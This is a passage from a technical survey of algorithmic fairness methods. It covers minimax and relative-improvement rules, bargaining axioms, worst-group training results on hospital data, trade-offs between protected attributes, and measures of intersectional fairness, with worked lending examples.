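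The main example uses the American Community Survey to predict the incomes of full-time workers in North Dakota from age alone. Age is about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for those of white workers. Minimax regret gives non-white workers 82% of their achievable improvement and white workers −74%, so predictions for white workers are worse than those of the baseline, which ignores age. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gives both groups 57%. This method never leaves a group below the baseline if the baseline is itself an available classifier, because choosing the baseline would give every group an improvement of zero.

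The example can also support minimax regret. If the achievable improvement for white workers is 1 unit of error, the achievable improvement for non-white workers is about 10. Under minimax regret, each group's error is about 1.8 units above its best. Under relative improvement, the gap is 0.43 units for white workers and 4.3 for non-white workers. Switching from minimax regret to relative improvement therefore lowers white workers' error by about 1.3 units and raises non-white workers' error by about 2.5. Someone who thinks that equal errors matter equally, whoever suffers them, could reasonably prefer the regret solution.

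Minimax regret favours whichever group has more to gain, so it does not always favour the same one. In Hawaii, where age predicts income far better for white workers than for non-white workers, it gave white workers 78% of their achievable improvement and non-white workers 24%.

To find out how common such differences are, Han and colleagues examined 400 configurations, one for each combination of 50 states, two groupings (sex or race) and four single features (age, education, marital status and head-of-household status). For each configuration, they divided one group's achievable improvement by the other's. The ratio ranged from 0.04 to 3.48. It was between 0.8 and 1.25 in 27% of the configurations, and one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other in 26%. Models with a single feature exaggerate these differences. With all four features, the ratio in California was 1.22 by sex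 and 1.14 by race, but the ratio by race was still 1.71 in Hawaii and 0.32 in North Dakota.

### Groups as bargainers

Han and colleagues connect these rules using bargaining theory, which studies how parties might divide the gains from an agreement. The groups are the players, and each wants a low risk. The baseline represents what each group gets without an agreement, and the ideal point represents what each would get if it could dictate the terms. Maximising the smallest relative improvement is a solution that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. Minimax risk and minimax regret match other known solutions, as does Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the groups' gains over the baseline.

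This connection supplies a set of axioms for comparing the rules:

- *Pareto optimality*: no available classifier dominates the chosen one.
- *Symmetry*: swapping the groups' names swaps their results and changes nothing else.
- *Scale invariance*: the choice stays the same if someone multiplies one group's losses by a positive number or adds a constant to them.
- *Individual monotonicity*: if more classifiers become available and the other group's best possible risk stays the same, a group does not end up worse off.

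With two groups and convex losses, relative improvement is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Minimax regret fails scale invariance. Nash's rule satisfies the first three axioms but fails the fourth, because a group can end up worse off when the bank switches to a more flexible type of model.

The weight this result deserves depends mostly on whether scale invariance suits the setting. The axiom is attractive when a unit of loss means something different in each group. It is much less attractive when the unit is the same everywhere, such as one wrongly refused loan, because the rule then ignores how many people are affected. Han and colleagues suggest that practitioners decide which axioms matter in their setting and choose the rule accordingly, and they do not claim that their own rule is always best. The bargaining analogy is less helpful for choosing the baseline, because the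 groups never actually negotiate, and if they did and failed to agree, a bank would not go back to approving everyone.

### More than two groups

With three or more groups, even relative improvement can select a dominated classifier. Suppose one classifier gives three groups 50%, 60% and 60% of their achievable improvement, and another gives them 50%, 60% and 90%. The second dominates the first, but the rule ranks them equally because the smallest value is 50% for both. This cannot happen if the losses are strictly convex, because a model halfway between the two would then give every group more than 50% and rank above both.

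Han and colleagues report a theorem, proved by Roth in 1979, that no rule satisfies all four axioms (Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity) when there are more than two groups. For example, suppose the bank's models can give young, middle-aged and old applicants (100%, 0%, 100%) of their achievable improvement, or (0%, 100%, 100%), or any mixture of the two. Any gain for the young is then a loss for the middle-aged, while the old always get 100%, so Pareto optimality and symmetry require (50%, 50%, 100%). Now suppose a more flexible type of model adds the option (100%, 100%, 0%) and all mixtures with it. The three groups are now in identical positions, so the same two axioms require 67% for each. The old drop from 100% to 67%, although the bank has only gained options and no group's best possible result has changed. This violates individual monotonicity,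 and the conflict arises without using scale invariance.

A lexicographic rule fixes some of these problems. It maximises the smallest relative improvement, breaks ties by the second smallest, then the third, and so on. In the earlier example it would choose the classifier that gives the third group 90%. Building on Imai's 1983 work, Han and colleagues show that this rule always gives a Pareto-optimal result and keeps symmetry and scale invariance. It satisfies only a weaker form of monotonicity, which protects a group when new options leave the possibilities for the other groups unchanged. This does not protect the old applicants in the example, because the young and the middle-aged can now reach 100% together. Han and colleagues leave open how to compute the lexicographic solution efficiently, which becomes harder as groups are added.

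### Objections to minimax

Minimax is easiest to defend when the worst-off group has a high risk because the classifier fits it poorly. If the group is simply harder to predict, minimax can raise other groups' risk a lot while lowering that group's risk only slightly. In the earlier example with repayment rates of 90% for older and 60% for younger applicants and groups of equal size, standard training predicts 0.75 for everyone. The younger applicants have the higher risk, so minimax lowers the prediction to 0.60. Their risk falls by 0.023, while the older applicants' risk rises by 0.068, three times as much. Minimax regret would leave the prediction at 0.75, where each group's risk is the same amount above its own minimum.

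Which group counts as worst also depends on the measure. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, predicted deaths among 212,140 hospital patients in California and found that the groups' average losses mostly followed their death rates. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that simply assigned every patient their group's death rate would have a cross-entropy of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one, so a minimax rule based on this loss would tend to favour the oldest patients. But the standard model was just as bad at ranking patients by risk in the 18 to 30 group as in the oldest group. In both, when a patient who died was compared with one who survived, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk only 73% of the time.

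Pfohl and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting from each group's loss the part due to its death rate. This compares how much the classifier improves, for each group, on a baseline that predicts the group's death rate for every member.

The worst-served group need not be disadvantaged. On Adult, standard training is less accurate for men than for women, so minimax puts extra weight on men. Han and colleagues call minimax "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that social institutions should make the worst-off as well off as possible. Rawls was concerned with people's prospects over a whole life, and a group's error rate under one classifier may be a poor measure of those prospects.

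Another objection is that minimax takes no account of how many people are made worse off by an improvement. Martinez and colleagues also applied their method to photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, with each diagnosis as its own group. Accuracy on ordinary moles, which made up 67% of the images, fell from 93.7% to 64.1%. Accuracy on melanomas rose from 43.7% to 67.5%. On dermatofibromas, harmless growths that made up 1.1% of the images, it rose from 2.6% to 69.6%. Per 1,000 images, that is about 200 more mistakes on moles in exchange for 26 more correct melanomas and 7 more correct dermatofibromas. Many doctors would accept extra biopsies to catch the melanomas, but hardly to catch the dermatofibromas. Minimax doesn't distinguish between the two because it is based only on each group's risk, not on the consequences of the mistakes.

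The minimax rule can be softened without giving up its aim. Martinez and colleagues suggest limiting the ratio between the group weights. At the point that a weighted sum selects on a smooth front, a small further reduction in one group's risk raises another group's risk by that reduction times the ratio of their weights. In the example with rates of 90% and 60%, minimax puts no weight on the older applicants, so it places no limit on their loss. If the younger applicants may count for at most three times as much, the prediction is 0.675. The younger applicants then get 75% of the gain they would get under minimax, and the older ones bear 42% of the loss they would bear under it. The cap on group risk in the second version of Diana and colleagues' game serves a similar purpose.

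Minimax also gives no control over any other fairness metric, which is why Tanji and colleagues developed BADR.

### Worst-group methods against standard training

Pfohl and colleagues also tested methods of this kind on five prediction tasks from three hospital databases, grouping patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity. They compared standard training with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing model settings by the worst group's results, and five versions of training that gives more weight to whichever group is doing worst. With few exceptions, none of these beat standard training overall, for the worst group, or for any single group. When they grouped patients by age and trained for the worst group, predictions became less accurate, especially for younger patients. One exception was balanced sampling, which roughly halved the calibration error for Black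 patients in the Californian data, so their predicted risks came closer to actual death rates.

One of Pfohl and colleagues' databases was MIMIC-III, which also supplied Martinez and colleagues' hospital records, and standard training did best on it by every measure. This is compatible with the large gain Martinez and colleagues found, which they obtained by treating patients who died as separate groups. Pfohl and colleagues used only demographic groups. They also judged models by loss, ranking and calibration, which will not improve under a method that mainly makes a model predict death more often.

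Reweighting could also be expected to do little in these tests because the models trained on the Californian data had each patient's age, sex and race among their features. When a flexible model includes group membership, improving its predictions for one group hardly worsens them for another, so different weights lead to much the same classifier. The remaining errors come from noise and a shortage of data, so Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data on badly served groups, or additional features that make their outcomes easier to predict. Worst-group methods may help more where the law or the bank's own policy keeps sensitive attributes out of the model.

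Pfohl and colleagues warn that they may have missed some benefits because they mostly used flexible models and large datasets. Their estimates for small groups were also imprecise. For patients aged 18 to 30 in the Californian data, the 95% confidence interval for the ranking measure ran from 64% to 80%, so a worst-group method could have helped these patients noticeably without the study detecting it. They also grouped patients by one attribute at a time, so a model that failed only older Black women could still have looked adequate for older patients, for Black patients and for women.

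## Whether fairness on one attribute costs fairness on another

When a bank closes its approval gap between men and women, the gap between younger and older applicants may widen or narrow, and the bank can only find out which from data. Any trade-off between attributes is separate from the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Fairness on one attribute need not conflict with fairness on another, because a classifier that approves everyone at the same rate has no gap on any attribute. But a method that reduces the gap on one attribute can widen the gap on another, and closing both gaps can reduce accuracy more than closing one.

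### How one correction changes another gap

Suppose 400 people apply to a bank, half of them women and half of them 60 or over. The bank approves 80% of younger men, 60% of older men, 60% of younger women and 40% of older women. It then closes the sex gap by raising the approval rates for younger and older women by the same number of percentage points. The effect on the age gap depends on how many of the women are older.

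| | Most women older | Sex and age unrelated | Most women younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women: younger, older | 50, 150 | 100, 100 | 150, 50 |
| Men: younger, older | 150, 50 | 100, 100 | 50, 150 |
| Men approved, of 200 | 150 | 140 | 130 |
| Women approved, of 200 | 90 → 150 | 100 → 140 | 110 → 130 |
| Younger approved, of 200 | 150 → 165 | 140 → 160 | 130 → 145 |
| Older approved, of 200 | 90 → 135 | 100 → 120 | 110 → 115 |
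| Age gap | 30 → 15 points | 20 → 20 points | 10 → 15 points |

When most women are older, most of the extra approvals go to the age group with the lower rate, and the age gap halves. When most women are younger, the gap grows. If the correction raises women's approval rate by d points, the age gap narrows by

d × (share of women among older applicants − share of women among younger applicants),

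and a negative result means that it widens. With groups of equal size, the term in brackets is the correlation between being a woman and being older, which is 0.5, 0 and −0.5 in the three columns.

The bank could have avoided the harm in the last column by giving all 20 extra approvals to older women. Men, women, younger applicants and older applicants would then each have 130 approvals, so the same number of loans would close both gaps. The age gap widened because the bank didn't consider age when it made the correction, not because closing one gap requires widening the other. Whether giving the approvals to older women would reduce accuracy depends on how many of those 20 women would repay.

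Targeting a correction this way requires data on the other attribute. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of pay, which can be lower both for women and for people who look after children. Correcting for gender alone may then disadvantage men who look after children.

### Both disparities as objectives

Liu and Vicente tested for a conflict between attributes by training models on the Adult dataset with three objectives: prediction loss, disparity by sex and disparity by race. They used PF-SMG, their algorithm for finding a whole Pareto front. They measured disparity by sex with the squared covariance. For race, they calculated the squared covariance for each racial category against everyone else and used a smooth approximation of the largest value. They plotted the nondominated models by the two disparities and saw no conflict between the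 disparities, though they accept that one could occur on other data.

The choice of measure makes this result less surprising. Their model's score is a weighted sum of the features, Σₖ cₖzₖ + b, so its covariance with an attribute A is

Σₖ cₖ Cov(A, zₖ).

Setting this covariance to zero imposes one linear equation on the coefficients cₖ. Sex contributes one equation, and Adult's five racial categories contribute four, because the fifth follows from the others. A model with more than five coefficients can always satisfy all five equations without setting every coefficient to zero. The covariances for sex and race can therefore both be zero in the same model, but how much this increases the loss remains an open question.

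A conflict may also appear only at some levels of accuracy. Liu and Vicente found a small conflict of this kind between demographic parity and equal opportunity on COMPAS, although the two measures did not conflict elsewhere. Their Adult experiment is good evidence that a linear model can reduce both covariances together on that dataset. It is weaker evidence about approval rates, which can differ even when the covariance is zero, and provides little evidence about other datasets.

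### Methods that correct one attribute and ignore another

Most fairness methods handle one attribute at a time. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested how 11 of these methods affect an attribute they leave out. They used Adult, COMPAS, a dataset on credit-card default and two on the use of medical care. Each dataset had two sensitive attributes, either sex and race or sex and age. They corrected for one attribute and measured the disparity on the other, using four kinds of model and three measures of disparity, which gave 120 scenarios per method. They averaged each result over 20 random splits of the data.

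The disparity on the neglected attribute grew in 57.5% of scenarios on average, but a correction with no real effect on that attribute would still appear to increase the disparity about half the time by chance. The more informative figure is the share of scenarios where the worsening was both statistically significant and large, which averaged 29.1%. "Large" here is relative to the variation between splits, so a small but consistent change can qualify.

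The methods differed greatly in how often they worsened fairness on the other attribute. Reweighting the training examples did so in 49.2% of scenarios, but with a large effect in only 2.5%, which is about what one would expect from a method with no side effects. Reject option classification, which changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one, did so in 85.0% of scenarios, with a large effect in 68.3%. Chen and colleagues explain that white women and non-white men often get uncertain predictions because each group has one advantaged and one disadvantaged characteristic. A correction for sex then moves favourable decisions from non-white men to white women, which widens the gap by race.

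Chen and colleagues also found less harm where the two disadvantaged groups overlapped more, with a rank correlation of −0.64 over ten tasks. This matches the direction predicted from the table of counts, but overlap can explain only a little of the harm, and the design of the method probably matters more. The correlations between attributes ranged from −0.07 to 0.10, so by the formula above a 20-point correction would change the other gap by roughly two points at most. The two medical datasets had almost the same correlation, yet the other attribute worsened in about 69% of scenarios on one and 50% on the other.

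Results in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) support this explanation. Adding synthetic people to the training data alters the relationships among all the features, and two methods that do this roughly doubled the gap in approval rates on the neglected attribute. With five other methods, none of the three disparity measures changed by more than 5% on average, though rises and falls may have cancelled out. Xiao and colleagues' own method, one of the five, changes the recorded sensitive attribute of some people, for example by listing some high-earning men as women, until sex and income are uncorrelated in the training data. It leaves race and every other entry unchanged.

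Studies of medical prediction also report mixed results. *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* found that, across four populations, fairness often, but not always, worsened on the attributes the correction ignored. Dang, Campello and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*, tested seven methods that adjust a finished model's predictions and report that the side effects depended on the method and on negative correlation between attributes.

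In *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*, Wang and Yang (2025) predicted which of 10,673 patients would fail to complete treatment for substance use. They measured disparity as the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, given here in percentage points.

| Correction | Disparity by race | Disparity by sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 5.7 |
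| Race only | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| Sex only | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Both at once | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Race, then sex | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Sex, then race | 3.7 | 2.9 |

Correcting for one attribute alone slightly increased the disparity on the other, and two competing methods produced the same pattern. But the test set included only about 37 non-white patients who did not complete treatment. A different prediction for one of them can change the racial disparity by 1.4 points, more than the rise from 5.1 to 6.0, so this is weak evidence that correcting for one attribute worsens disparity on the other.

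In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to avoid gender bias in multiple-choice questions, then tested them on questions about other attributes, such as age, religion and disability. Overall accuracy rose for every attribute. But half of the questions do not give enough information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown". On these, all three models became less accurate about physical appearance. A wrong answer can name either person in the question, so the decline does not by itself mean that the models relied more on stereotypes.

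Some apparent trade-offs may also come from general damage to the model. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025), methods aimed at racial bias lowered a combined score for language ability and lack of stereotyping by 3.2 points on questions about professions and by 1.7 points on race itself.

### The cost of correcting two attributes together

Chen and colleagues also applied each method to both attributes at once and compared the loss of performance with the loss from correcting for only one. The figures are average relative changes from the uncorrected model. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are right, recall is the share of actual positives that it finds, and the F1-score combines the two. All three are averages over the favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

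| | One attribute | Two attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −2.1% | −2.4% |
| Precision | −2.3% | −2.4% |
| Recall | +1.3% | +0.5% |
| F1-score | −0.8% | −1.7% |

Adding a second attribute barely lowered accuracy or precision any further, but it doubled the fall in the F1-score. Chen and colleagues conclude that studies should not report accuracy alone. However, most of the doubling comes from one method, prejudice remover, whose loss of F1-score grew from 3.4% to 10.4%. Without it, the average loss rises from 0.6% to 0.9%.

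In Wang and Yang's experiment, correcting both attributes at once reduced both disparities, though each fell less than when it was corrected alone. The model's ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, selected training records to reduce disparities on several attributes of Adult, COMPAS and a bank's marketing data. Measured discrimination in the datasets fell by 28% on average, and the models trained on them did not perform significantly worse.

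These averages do not show which groups gained. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined each combination of two attributes separately and found that the methods tended to lower approval rates for the most advantaged group and raise them for the two least advantaged. For the second most advantaged group, increases and decreases were about equally common. This pattern is redistribution rather than the levelling down found earlier in image and language models, where the most advantaged group lost and the least advantaged did not gain.

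### Correcting attributes one after another

Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2024), in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, adjust a finished model's scores for one attribute at a time. To correct for sex, their method finds a woman's rank among women, looks up the score at the same rank among men, and averages the two scores according to the sizes of the groups. Suppose 40% of applicants are women, and the 70th percentile is a score of 0.50 among women and 0.70 among men. A woman and a man at that percentile both receive

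0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.62.

Men and women then have the same distribution of scores, and therefore equal approval rates at any threshold. The rule comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while minimising a chosen quantity, here the squared change in scores. The bank can then correct the new scores for age in the same way.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on census records of 600,041 people in ten southern US states, predicting who earned more than $50,000. Correcting for gender and race reduced their total measure of unfairness from 0.354 to 0.009, while the F1-score fell from 0.753 to 0.730. They state that the order of correction affects the intermediate steps but not the final predictions. In a version that predicted income itself, correcting for race first lowered the predictions for women outside the racial minority, who would have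 reason to object if the correction for gender were delayed or never made.

The claim about order does not hold in general. The first column of the table of counts, where most women are older, gives a counterexample if the approval rates are read as average scores and each correction shifts everyone in a group by the same amount. The method does roughly that when scores vary widely within groups. Correcting for sex and then age leaves women 7.5 points ahead of men, because the second correction raises older applicants' scores and most of them are women. Correcting for age and then sex leaves older applicants 7.5 points ahead of younger ones. Alternating the corrections shrinks the remaining gap. Gender and race are probably almost uncorrelated in the census data, which would explain why so little unfairness was left.

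Wang and Yang found a different effect of order: the attribute they corrected first ended up with the smaller disparity. Their method penalises later steps for undoing earlier ones, so it protects the first correction but weakens the second. These differences are also small for a test set of that size.

Hu and colleagues also state that correcting the attributes in turn gives the same result as correcting all their combinations at once. The last column of the table is a counterexample. After the bank gives its 20 extra approvals to older women, the rates are 80% for younger men and older women and 60% for older men and younger women. If these were average scores, with the same spread in each of the four groups, men and women would have the same distribution of scores, as would younger and older applicants. Correcting the attributes in turn would therefore change nothing, and older women would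 stay 20 points ahead of younger women.

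## Fairness on each attribute against fairness at their intersections

The 20-point gap that remains after those corrections is mild. Suppose instead that 400 people apply, 100 in each intersectional group, and the bank approves every younger man and every older woman but nobody else.

| Approved | Under 60 | 60 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Women | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
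| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can approve 50% of every marginal group and still give no loans to two of the four intersectional groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives this example with race and gender, using a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. The paper calls the problem fairness gerrymandering, and it can arise by accident or by design. Equal opportunity can fail in the same way. If half of each intersectional group would repay, a bank could approve all the good payers in two groups that share neither race nor gender, and none in the other two. The disparity for each attribute is then zero, so neither adding the disparities nor taking the larger one reveals the problem. *Redefining Fairness* (Wang, Yin and colleagues) makes this point with a similar lending example.

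Approval rates can satisfy parity by both sex and age and still differ between intersectional groups. Write YM, OM, YW and OW for the approval rates of younger men, older men, younger women and older women. If the four groups are the same size, parity by sex means YM + OM = YW + OW, and parity by age means YM + YW = OM + OW. Together these equations give YM = OW and OM = YW, but they don't limit the gap between the two pairs.

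The number of ways intersectional groups can differ despite parity on each attribute grows quickly as attributes are added. With m two-valued attributes, there are 2^m group approval rates and only m parity conditions. Apart from the overall approval rate, that leaves 2^m − m − 1 independent ways for the groups to differ without affecting any marginal rate: one for two attributes, four for three and 1,013 for ten. Checking attributes in pairs can also miss disparities. With three attributes, a bank could approve four of the eight groups, chosen so that changing any one attribute reverses the decision. Every group defined by two attributes would then have an approval rate of 50%, while each group defined by all three would have a rate of either 100% or 0%.

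### From the intersections back to each attribute

Fairness at the intersections implies fairness on each attribute, because each marginal rate is an average of intersectional rates, weighted by group size. If every intersectional group has an approval rate of 70%, so does every marginal group. An average also lies between the smallest and largest values that go into it, so no marginal gap can exceed the largest intersectional gap. The same holds for equal opportunity, where the weights are shares of those who would repay, and for group risk. A bank that caps the risk of every intersectional group therefore also caps the risk of every marginal group.

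This limits the size of a marginal gap but not its direction. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of university admissions with two genders, A and B, and two races. Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race, 93% against 87% in one and 73% against 69% in the other. But gender B has the higher rate overall, 83% against 78%, because most applicants of gender A belong to the race with the lower rates. The marginal gap of 5 points is well below the largest intersectional gap of 24 points, but it favours gender B, which has the lower rate within each race.

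The rule about averages holds only if the average includes every group, but audits often leave out groups with too few people to measure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, use a dataset of 1,994 communities and 18 yes-or-no attributes. Of the 262,144 possible groups, 1,180 occur in the data, and 1,175 of those each contain at most 1% of the communities. An audit that dropped groups of that size would check only five.

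Suppose that several attributes divide a bank's 600 male applicants into three groups of 200 and its 400 female applicants into 40 groups of ten. An audit that skips groups of fewer than 50 people would cover only men. It would pass a classifier that approves 70% of each group of men and no women. How much disparity an audit can miss depends on the total share of people it leaves out, not on the size of each omitted group. If the omitted groups make up a share s of all women, and the remaining women have an approval rate of r, the rate for all women can be anywhere from (1 − s)r to (1 − s)r + s.

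As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose putting the marginal groups back on the list as separate groups, together with the combinations of two attributes that are large enough. When they removed the marginal groups, disparities on single attributes could grow even though the intersectional score stayed low.

Part of that result comes from the score, which multiplies each group's disparity by the group's share of the data. Kim and colleagues illustrate intersectional fairness without marginal fairness using four groups of ten people, with approval rates of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. Each group's rate is 40 points from the average and each group has a quarter of the people, so the score is only 0.1, even though the rates for the two values of one attribute are 90% and 10%. But the intersectional rates are also 80 points apart, and the example omits no group. The low score comes from weighting by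 size, and the example is consistent with the rule about averages.

### Four ways to measure an intersectional gap

Wang and colleagues use the simplest measure, the *largest gap* between any two intersectional groups. Three others are common. In the formulas, g and g′ are intersectional groups.

*Size-weighted subgroup disparity*, from Kearns and colleagues, is

max over g of Pr(g) · | Pr(Ŷ = 1 | g) − Pr(Ŷ = 1) |,

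where Pr(g) is the group's share of the population. Kearns and colleagues allow any chosen collection of groups, and the calculations here use only the intersectional ones.

*Differential fairness*, from Foulds and colleagues, compares ratios. Its score is the smallest ε for which

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr(Ŷ = y | g) / Pr(Ŷ = y | g′) ≤ e^ε

for every pair of groups and for both outcomes, approval and refusal. A score of 0 means equal rates. Because a single zero rate makes the score infinite, Foulds and colleagues also define a smoothed version, which adds α imaginary approvals and α imaginary refusals to every group.

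*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) proposes the *worst-case ratio*, the lowest group rate divided by the highest. For approvals, a ratio of 1 means all groups have equal rates, and 0 means some group gets no approvals.

The table applies these measures to three classifiers, each with 400 applicants. The first is the four-group example. The second approves half of each of three groups of 130 and refuses all ten people in the fourth. The third approves 99% of each of three groups of 100 and 98% of the fourth.

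| | Opposite groups excluded | Ten people excluded | 99% against 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 100 points | 50 points | 1 point |
| Size-weighted disparity | 0.125 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Differential fairness | infinite | infinite | 0.69 |
| Differential fairness, smoothed with α = 1 | 4.62 | 1.79 | 0.41 |
| Worst-case ratio | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

The ten excluded people barely affect the size-weighted disparity. Kearns and colleagues accept this because nobody can reliably estimate the rates of very small groups. Foulds and colleagues object that minorities are the people such a measure should protect. In their example, a classifier approves 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The size-weighted disparity is 0.175 when the minority is half the population and 0.007 when it is 1%, though the classifier treats its members the same in both cases. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that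 someone who cares about total welfare could defend the weighting.

Weighting disparity by group size can hide the exclusion of much of the population, not only of small groups. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, describe a population with one group of 1% and 990 groups of 0.1% each. Two classifiers both approve everyone in the largest group. The first also approves half of every other group, while the second approves everyone in 495 of the small groups and no one in the other 495. Both have a size-weighted disparity of 0.00495, which comes from the largest group, even though the second excludes almost half the population. Adding larger combinations to the list of groups would reveal this exclusion only if the refused groups had some attribute value in common.

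Weighting a group's disparity by its size has a natural interpretation. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing the size-weighted disparity by Pr(Ŷ = 1) · Pr(Ŷ = 0) gives the difference between the group's share of the approved and its share of the refused. In the four-group example this is 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5, since younger men are half of the approved and none of the refused. The divisor is the same for every group, so the same group is worst on both measures.

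Ratios have the opposite fault of ignoring group size. Refusing ten people can produce the same worst-case ratio as refusing 200, and a very small group can have no approvals by chance. Ratios also magnify differences between rare outcomes. The third classifier refuses 2% of one group and 1% of the others. Differential fairness gives this twofold difference the same score, 0.69, as approval rates of 60% and 30%, while the worst-case ratio for approvals is close to 1. Which measure is better depends on whether a refusal is a minor inconvenience or a serious harm.

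Smoothing makes the score depend on group size again. With α = 1, total exclusion of opposite groups scores 4.62 when each group has 100 members but 2.40 when each has ten. Smoothing also gives a group with no members in the data an approval rate of exactly 50%. When there are many groups and few people, the score therefore depends mostly on α, as Molina and Loiseau found in experiments.

Ghosh and colleagues applied their ratio to a model that predicts which law students will pass the bar exam. Among those who passed, the model wrongly predicted failure for 0.6% of women and 1.7% of men, and for 1.0% of white and 2.6% of non-white students. Across eight combinations of gender and race, the rate ranged from 0.24% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men, so the ratio of lowest to highest was 0.037. Some of this wider range comes from splitting "non-white" into three categories rather than from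 combining attributes. The lowest rate would also correspond to a single error among 417 women, in which case a second error would double the ratio.

### When marginal gaps limit intersectional ones

Marginal rates do reveal something about the intersections if the attributes combine in a simple way. Molina and Loiseau use the same measure as differential fairness, and they prove an exact result for attributes that are statistically independent, both among all applicants and among those who receive the same decision. For approvals alone, the approval rate of an intersectional group is then

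Pr(Ŷ = 1 | sex, age) = Pr(Ŷ = 1) · [Pr(Ŷ = 1 | sex) / Pr(Ŷ = 1)] · [Pr(Ŷ = 1 | age) / Pr(Ŷ = 1)].

Suppose the bank approves 50% of applicants overall, 60% of men and of younger people, and 40% of women and of older people. The formula gives 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 72% for younger men, 48% for older men and younger women, and 32% for older women. The approval ratio is 1.5 between men and women and 1.5 between younger and older people. These multiply to a ratio of 2.25 between younger men and older women, so the logarithms of the ratios add.

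The four-group example violates one of the conditions. Sex and age are unrelated among the applicants, but among the approved everyone over 60 is a woman. The bank could not have detected this dependence from data on the applicants alone, because the classifier creates it.

A more general form of the result also covers refusals and states that the intersectional ε is at most the sum of the marginal ones. This is weaker than it sounds for a yes-or-no decision, because the independence conditions can all hold only if at most one attribute has a marginal gap, which leaves at most one term of the sum above zero. If two attributes are each distributed differently among the approved and the refused, and are independent within both sets, they must be correlated once the sets are pooled. Molina and Loiseau say that the conditions are too strong to expect in practice.

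To relax them, they introduce a bound that may fail for a small share of comparisons. Pick a decision at random, then two people who received it, and compare how common that decision is in their two groups. With probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm of the ratio is no larger than the marginal sum plus

2√2 · s* / √δ,

where s* measures how far the attributes are from independence. The authors describe their bounds as loose, and a milder version of the four-group example, which they also use, shows how loose. If the approval rates are 75% and 25% instead of 100% and 0%, the marginal gaps are zero and the true intersectional ε is ln 3, or 1.10. With δ = 0.1 the bound is about 4.25, which allows a ratio of 70 where the real one is 3.

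The random comparison can also miss large disparities between groups. In the original example, any two approved people come from groups with a 100% approval rate, and any two refused people come from groups with a 100% refusal rate. The ratio is always 1, so the classifier counts as perfectly fair. Approval rates of 99% and 1% also pass at δ = 0.1, because the two people come from differently treated groups only 2% of the time. Molina and Loiseau discuss a variant that compares each group with the overall rate, which would catch both cases.

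They suggest using the marginal sum in practice as an estimate instead of a bound. They tested it on 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census, with a model that predicts poverty and 12 different sets of eight attributes. On average, the estimate was reasonably close to the true intersectional value, and it improved when they treated some attributes jointly wherever they had enough data. But on synthetic data with randomly generated rates for ten attributes, the marginal sum was close to zero whatever the true value. The method therefore works when group differences come mostly through single attributes, which an auditor with only marginal data cannot check.

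### Disadvantage that adds up and disadvantage that exists only in combination

Older women may do badly because women do badly and older people do badly, with no added disadvantage from being both. Or a group may do badly only because of its particular combination of attributes, when neither attribute matters by itself. The two classifiers below, again with groups of equal size, show the difference.

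| | Adds up | Only in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 80% | 80% |
| Older men | 60% | 40% |
| Younger women | 60% | 40% |
| Older women | 40% | 80% |
| Gap by sex | 20 points | 0 |
| Gap by age | 20 points | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 80 points |
| Largest gap | 40 points | 40 points |
| Size-weighted disparity | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Differential fairness | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Worst-case ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 |

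The *interaction* is OW − OM − YW + YM, which measures how much the difference between older and younger people changes from men to women. It is the only intersectional figure in the table that differs between the two classifiers, and this difference affects the remedy. In the first case, the bank can bring all four groups to 80% by raising approval rates by 20 points for women and by 20 points for older applicants. In the second case, there is no gap by sex or age, so correcting each attribute in turn would again change nothing.

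Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, argue that research on fair machine learning merges these two ideas. They call the first multiple discrimination and reserve "intersectional" for the second, following legal and social theory. They call the presence of both compounded discrimination.

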